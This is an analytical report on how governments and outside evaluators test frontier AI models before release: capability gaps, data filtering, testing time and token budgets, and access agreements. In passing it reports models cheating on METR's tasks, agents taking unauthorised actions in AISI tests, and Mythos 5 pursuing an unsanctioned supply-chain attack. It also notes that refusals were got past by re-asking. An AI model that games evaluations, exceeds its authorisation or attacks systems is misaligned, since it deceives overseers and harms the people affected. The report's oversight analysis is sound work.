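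The assessment's most important limit is that it reports no fine-tuning. Its scores describe what Kimi K3 could do in July with a standard set-up. Now that the weights are published, anybody can train the model on successful attacks or build better tools around it, and a determined user may well get better results.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI estimated the gap by matching each new open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier.

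AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It doesn't treat the estimate as a forecast. The comparison covers only hacking and can't show whether open models will soon match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

The gap gives defenders some time to prepare. During those months, only a few companies can offer a given level of hacking ability, and they can monitor customers and suspend them. Afterwards, anyone can get the same ability without those controls, often for less money. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on this test, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused AISI's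 narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### Does filtered training data hold up?

A developer loses most of its safeguards once other people run the weights. It can still leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

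Early results from filtering training data were encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. Che and colleagues had undone unlearning in 16 steps or fewer. UK AISI, which took part in the filtering work, described filtering as more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

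*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested the method on models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers, several of them from AISI, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins.

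Filtering worked at first, and it worked better on larger models. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed for other proteins. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they performed as well as the unfiltered ones. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and cost about $47 to $79. The retrained models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was small compared with what they regained.

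This result makes the earlier one look less reassuring. Ten thousand steps is far more than 16, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models would also cost less than $100. They add that an attacker would need suitable data and the skill to use it, and for some people those may be bigger obstacles than the money. The cost also rises with model size, and the largest language models are far bigger than any in either study. Filtering seems worth doing as one protection among several, but it is not a good reason to treat published weights as safe.

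Here, fine-tuning taught the models something new, since the researchers had removed the viral sequences before training began. The experiment therefore measured how much effort it takes to add an ability, whereas Che and colleagues measured how much it takes to uncover one. A government needs both measurements for an open model. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because filtering can leave relevant knowledge behind. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests suggesting that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of open biological models such as Evo 2, where common techniques can recover it.

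To tell the two apart, testers need records that developers don't usually publish with the weights. Maiwald and colleagues knew what filtering had removed because they also trained an unfiltered version of each model. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its abilities by training it on those genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability they restored.

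Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of information that would help, including how much dual-use material the training data contained and how much of it the filters missed. Such records would also help a tester check whether the training data included the test questions. If it did, a high score might reflect memory more than skill. A government that downloads the weights has complete access to the model, but still depends on what the developer is willing to disclose about the model's training history.

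## How time, model version and company information change the result

Two testers can receive the same model through the same interface, with the same safeguards off, and still reach different conclusions about what it can do. One may have five working days and the other a month. One may have an early checkpoint that the company later changes, or know which tools and settings the company's staff used to get their best scores. The company decides how much time, which version and what information each tester gets. Much of the evidence on these terms comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, which describes its access in unusual detail. METR mostly studies whether AI systems could escape human control, not whether people could misuse them.

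### A week or a month

Charnock and colleagues report that the EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers often get much less time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute, which compares companies' safety practices, recorded the longest continuous period that several companies gave any outside tester before a 2025 release. OpenAI gave between two and three weeks, for GPT-5, while Google gave between three and five weeks and xAI gave more than five.

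These testing periods are maximums, so a government body may have had less time. A long testing period also doesn't guarantee good access. Google switched off its safety filters for testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not give them a helpful-only version, so they could have spent five weeks testing a model that still refused requests.

A week is enough to run existing tests, so AISI can learn a good deal in that time using the hacking tasks and simulated networks it has already built. But Charnock and colleagues say that even with three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools suited to the model or rerun tests that failed.

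Reruns matter because a failure can be the tester's fault. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then read through failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The correction was small compared with the overall uncertainty, but a tester without time to read the failed runs would have missed it.

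More time can also change a tester's mind. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. Its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a one-week visit, METR would probably have formed only one of those views.

### Runs that stop too early

Time also limits how long each attempt can run. Testers usually cap each attempt at a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The tester chooses the cap but has to stay within the company's quota. Google and xAI let outside testers send more requests than customers could, but still limited the number.

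In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens per attempt on some private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after using more than 10 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

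A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, estimated that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones", the 20-hour simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million would therefore have recorded no complete runs for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and might have told ministers that no model could carry out such an attack.

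AISI also estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper at the higher cap, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A government that keeps an old cap to compare results across years will underestimate the newest models most.

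More computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. A model that gives advice on laboratory work usually gets no such feedback, so short runs may well distort biology scores less than hacking scores.

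Even a high token limit can be too low to show a model's full ability. AISI gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each narrow task and 100 million for each simulated attack, and OpenAI reports that performance was still improving up to those limits. AISI now wants evaluators to publish the full curve of scores against token budget, which would show readers whether a model's performance had levelled off or the model had run out of tokens.

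### What three successes in ten can show

In AISI's first published results, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were about 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. If it were about 65%, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare. An attacker would need about 15 attempts per success on average at the low end of that range, and fewer than two at the high end.

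With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%. Ten times as many attempts make it only about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a hundred would cost about $8,500, which a national institute can afford. It may have more trouble fitting the attempts into the window and the quota, and finding staff to read the transcripts.

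A tester with a fixed token quota has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. A billion tokens is enough for ten attempts of 100 million tokens or a hundred attempts of 10 million. On "The Last Ones", the hundred short attempts would presumably all fail, and the tester could report with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 3%. That would be correct for attempts of 10 million tokens but badly misleading as a measure of the model's ability. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops tests once their estimates are precise or stable enough. It can save tokens for tests whose results are still uncertain, but the tester still has to set a sensible token cap for each attempt.

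### When the tested model is not the released one

Companies often have to give testers a checkpoint from before the end of training, which may be weaker than the final model because later training adds ability. Epoch AI found that an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026.

An early checkpoint can also be stronger than the released model. Companies may use late training to improve refusals or tone or to lower costs, and the model can lose some skill in the process. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the final model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, but he is guessing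 from the difference between the versions.

To know what a result means for the released model, a tester has to know whether the version tested was stronger or weaker. METR thought it unlikely that the early version of Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. That conclusion should also hold for the released model, which is weaker at this kind of work. It would have been much less reassuring if the early version had been the weaker one. But if a weaker version writes a working exploit, the released model can probably write one too, while it may not be able to repeat a stronger version's success. Which version is stronger can also depend on the subject, since a version that is better at AI research may be worse at hacking.

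SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release. OpenAI says the two checkpoints SecureBio used "differ slightly" from the deployed model and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version. OpenAI says only that the launch checkpoint CAISI and AISI received was "representative". Neither description specifies how much training followed these checkpoints or what it was for.

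A result from one version of a model can be applied to another only if the company discloses which checkpoint the tester had, when it was saved, what training came afterwards, and any differences in the system prompt, tools and safeguards. The most useful evidence would be scores for both versions on the same tests, preferably tests that closely reflect the danger in question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from 50% to 60%, though, a tester would need nearly 400 independent attempts with each version.

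### Release dates and changing models

Companies have practical reasons for short testing periods. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. Employees have to supervise the access and protect the company's secrets, and the few people experienced in this work may be busy elsewhere. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the testers' version no longer resembles the released one.

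The last point is the hardest to answer, because testers want both a long testing period and the final version. If the company waits until the model is finished, 20 business days of testing delay the release by about four weeks. If it starts earlier, the testers may study a version that differs from the one released. For a minor update, the extra information could easily be too little to justify a month's delay.

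A company can avoid much of this conflict by giving testers an early checkpoint for several weeks and the final candidate for a few days. They use the first period to build and debug their tests, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. For Sonnet 4.5, the outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on the snapshots and final versions. Having the company rerun the tests saves the testers time, but they have to trust its results.

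The staffing problem seems easier to solve. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also think the lightest level of access may be enough for minor updates. A company has a weaker case for limiting testers to a week when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, because old tests are then least likely to be adequate.

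### What the company already knows

Company information can settle a question that testing leaves open. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if METR discarded those attempts. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Without those scores, METR would have had much less reason to reject the highest estimate.

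Settings also affect the result. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own software. The task sets were not identical, but a tester who used only Codex would probably have underestimated the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex. The system prompt helps testers tell whether a model failed a task because the company told it to refuse or because it lacked the ability, and a summary of the training data helps them decide which dangerous subjects to concentrate on when time is short.

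Sometimes the company gives only an assurance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that there was "no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results". It also said that it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It had used a similar list of assurances for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading.

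A company's assurance should add more confidence when the company would be less likely to give it if the tester were wrong. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that its result badly understates the model, and that the company would always give the assurance if the result were sound. If the company would also give it half the time when the result was wrong, the assurance lowers the tester's estimate from 20% to 11%. If the company would do so only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 2%. The tester can't observe how likely the company is to give the assurance when the result is wrong. That likelihood can be high even if the company is honest, because a company that hasn't looked can truthfully say there is "no known evidence".

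A tester with fuller information can challenge the company's conclusions. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had supplied a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave METR much more to examine than a yes-or-no assurance would have.

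Companies often share confidential information only if they can review what the tester publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

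In its 11-week study of Anthropic, METR saw training and computing data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that the public version lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful because Anthropic removed it, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding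 them from a government tester bound to secrecy.

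## How governments obtain access, and what happened when it was withheld

The American and British governments have no general legal right to test an AI model before its developer releases it, so both depend on the company's consent. The European Union, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access. The weakness of relying on consent became public in September 2026, when Anthropic released its most capable hacking model to date without AISI having tested it.

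### American agreements and the June 2026 order

The US arrangements began with memoranda of understanding that the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them on August 29, 2024 as the first of their kind. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as legally non-binding, so either company could have stopped supplying models without breaking the law.

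On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions about weapons that they can't send to a company's servers. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but NIST mentions no duty to do so, no minimum testing period and no duty to publish results.

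The White House argued that month with its own supporters and with industry over whether to go further. More than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have AI vetted before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view inside the White House was against this, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models. Trump then postponed signing an order on testing after technology companies raised concerns, according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*. One dispute was over how long the government should have a model before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials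 wanted 14.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

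These terms are more limited than they may appear. The longest period in the order is 30 days, or about 21 working days, which barely covers the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum. The order doesn't specify which version of the model the government receives. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would never become a covered model. Biological testing would still depend on CAISI's separate agreements.

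The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework that would set the details. They finished it by early August, but officials told a handful of companies on August 4 that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that the test metrics and reporting requirements were undisclosed. Companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups on the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework's release by September.

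Some of this secrecy seems reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models on it, and foreign governments could see which attacks worry the agency most. Those risks justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but they don't seem to justify hiding how long the government keeps a model, which version it receives or who sees the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. Nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres that the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't take money from AI developers and already have secure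 facilities, but another layer of review would use up some of the 30 days.

The public has no right to any of the findings. The order only lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the companies' published cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may well have reported flaws privately, and it did find the ChatGPT Agent flaws in 2025, so the cards are weak evidence about the quality of its work and better evidence of how little of that work outsiders can check.

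### How voluntary is the American system?

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form". TechTarget warns that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts.

Events soon supported that reading. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The order's promise not to create a licensing system limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, and they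 can still use other laws. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

State laws put firmer duties on developers, but those duties concern information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may need to see a good deal inside the company, but none of these laws requires developers to give government testers a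 model.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI has relied on voluntary access since the British government founded it in 2023. Its money and skill have partly made up for its lack of legal power. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Microsoft has since signed an agreement with AISI similar to its American one, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the technology department that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point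 of use.

The EU has two separate routes to access. The "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice is for independent external evaluators, whom the company usually engages itself. The AI Act gives powers to the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when that information is not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

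The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. It is not publicly clear whether the AI Office has yet used its enforcement powers to gain access to a model against a developer's wishes. The powers apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they are probably more useful after release than before it. "Access" in Article 92 could mean an ordinary API connection, so if the AI Office wanted a helpful-only version, it would have to argue that it needed one.

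| Basis for access | Date | What it provides | What happens if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | August 2024 and May 2026 | Testing before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | No published penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Up to 30 days with models that cross a classified hacking threshold | No penalty in the order, but the government has other ways to apply pressure |
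| AISI's arrangements | Since 2023 | Whatever AISI and the company agree | No legal penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | "Appropriate" access for external evaluators | A company can decline to sign |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable from August 2026 | Documents, and access for the AI Office or its experts | Fines |

### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Like the other Fable and Mythos pairs, they share the same weights, and only approved organisations got Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that they had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. It also says that outside evaluators test versions with safety training, without it, or both. METR was one of the outside evaluators this time, but AISI was not.

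The Financial Times broke the news about a week later. This was the first time AISI had gone without access to a major model before its launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and comparable American organisations did get access. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same weeks. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to that test when asked about Anthropic. On September 10, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, the model from June, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

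AISI could still have opened an ordinary account for Fable 5.1. It would have learned something about how well the model finds flaws in source code, since Anthropic allowed all users to do that. It would probably have learned little about more dangerous work, such as writing exploits, because Anthropic had deliberately given its filters a wide safety margin there.

On September 24, Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request would delay AISI's access rather than ban it, but if US testing runs up to the launch date, AISI can test a model only after its release.

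On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, again allowing American developers to give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and a company called Frontier Design then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on November 9.

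About ten weeks separated the two releases. AISI estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones. If AISI could not properly examine this level of ability until the later model, British officials lost a substantial part of the time they would have had to prepare.

### Why it happened

An unnamed senior American official explained the request to Politico, saying that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has it first, and an agency that gets it early can patch its own systems. It's less clear why AISI, which shares research and testing with CAISI under a memorandum, should count as a risk during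 those weeks.

Anthropic gave a much shorter explanation, describing Mythos 5.1 in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and saying that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The announcement did not say who had decided on the restriction, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

People outside the decision offered other explanations. British officials feared a protectionist shift among American AI companies and thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. McBride's account fits the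 White House request better than Byrne's, but neither includes direct evidence of what officials or Anthropic were thinking.

The request probably caused the exclusion, since access came back soon after the White House withdrew the request, as one would expect if it had been the obstacle. But this isn't certain. LBC states it as fact, while Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The request became public more than three weeks after the release, and the reports don't establish when officials first made it. If the unnamed official was right about a standing policy, it covered both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in time. US agencies might have finished with one model and not the other, or OpenAI might have heard about the policy later.

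The Next Web suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Access did return with that launch, but only after a British minister had lobbied a foreign government, so it is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 was an exception. To test an American model, AISI now needs the US government's tolerance as well as the company's consent. Other countries have noticed the same problem. In July, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, delegates from national AI safety institutes meeting in Seoul asked for earlier information from the US government before it took similar action (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026). *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercuts safety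 work worldwide.

### What companies get in return

Companies benefit from giving governments access to their models. Skilled attackers look for faults before criminals do, and the September 2025 work with CAISI and AISI led to repairs that both OpenAI and Anthropic publicised. Testing by a government body also makes a company's safety claims more believable. RUSI argues that in the United States, giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and that the benefits of being called a trusted partner may outweigh the drawbacks.

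The consequences of refusing access depend on the government. Britain could do very little to Anthropic in September, and didn't criticise it in public. The American government can award contracts and impose export controls. Earlier in the year, it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of the company's models. RUSI believes a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request.

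The bargain can be put roughly as an inequality. Let b be what the company gains from being tested, s the cost of refusing, d the cost of delay and staff time, and h the harm to the company if testers find something damaging, which happens with probability p. Granting access pays when

b + s > d + p × h

Suppose b is 10, d is 4, h is 30 and the company loses nothing by refusing. If there is a 10% chance of a damaging finding, the right-hand side is 7, which is less than b, so the company agrees to the test. At 40% it is 16, and the company does better to refuse unless it would lose more than 6 by refusing. These invented numbers illustrate the standard worry about voluntary testing, that companies will withhold the models that most need a test.

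So far the record doesn't support this very well. Anthropic gave AISI Mythos Preview when it considered the model too dangerous for general release, and OpenAI kept supplying models after AISI had repeatedly broken their safeguards. One reason may be that b rises with p, since a company that expects serious faults gains more from hearing about them privately before launch. The one prominent refusal seems to have come from pressure by a government, which the inequality can represent only as a negative s.

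### Does dependence soften what testers publish?

A tester that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a motive to judge the current one leniently. It might delay a report, soften the wording or avoid a subject. METR has disclosed that OpenAI had to approve one of its posts, but the evidence of such pressure on government bodies is mostly indirect.

The limited evidence available suggests that UK AISI does not soften its findings to please the companies. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. On October 23 it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain. This was less than two weeks after news that its access would resume, and before the release of Mythos 5.2. An institute desperate to please Anthropic would have chosen a different time. There is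 also little sign that the companies retaliate. The August findings embarrassed OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra shortly afterwards.

This evidence is obviously incomplete, since published criticism can't show what AISI decided not to publish. The supply-chain attack also happened in AISI's own test, which gave the institute an unusually strong reason to explain it. The politicians were more cautious than the researchers. Asked about Mythos 5.1, the British government stressed that it was still working closely with Anthropic, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that officials played down the effect of the White House request. Their caution could be deference to a supplier or ordinary diplomacy towards an ally.

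CAISI has less to fear from a company's refusal because the rest of the US government backs it. But it works under directives from the commerce secretary, so any pressure on what it publishes is at least as likely to come from its superiors as from the companies it tests.

### The case for voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they give testers deeper access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In the same letter, he acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1.

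Much of what AISI has received would be difficult to require by law, such as Anthropic's account of the weaknesses in its own safeguards and the weekly meetings with OpenAI. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers volunteer their doubts about it. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator. A company that could be fined over a tester's findings will probably let its lawyers decide how much access to give.

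Ministers and officials who prefer voluntary arrangements also make a broader argument about regulation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a British minister told the House of Lords that the government would legislate where it needed to, and that the best rules take account of how a particular sector uses AI. In the United States, the June order presents heavy regulation as a threat to innovation. The British argument works well for a system that reads medical scans, since a health regulator already exists to supervise it, but badly for misuse. A model that writes exploits for anyone who asks doesn't belong to any one sector, and once somebody has used an exploit in an attack, it is too late for a regulator at the point of use to prevent it.

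### The case for compulsory access

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by saying that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued this more fully in July. It praised AISI's technical ability but said that its work has too little connection to any power to act, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. It wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). At an event in parliament on September 7, researchers and lawmakers called for licences for advanced AI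 and a statutory footing for AISI, as reported in Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026).

Some companies might even benefit from being compelled to give access. Under a voluntary system, a developer that gives testers a month risks falling a month behind a rival that doesn't. If every developer has to wait, the delay hurts each of them less. RUSI adds that companies now negotiate with governments individually, and that a shared standard would help them resist political pressure. The EU's powers have a published legal basis, whereas the American threshold is secret, so a company can't easily tell whether officials have applied it fairly.

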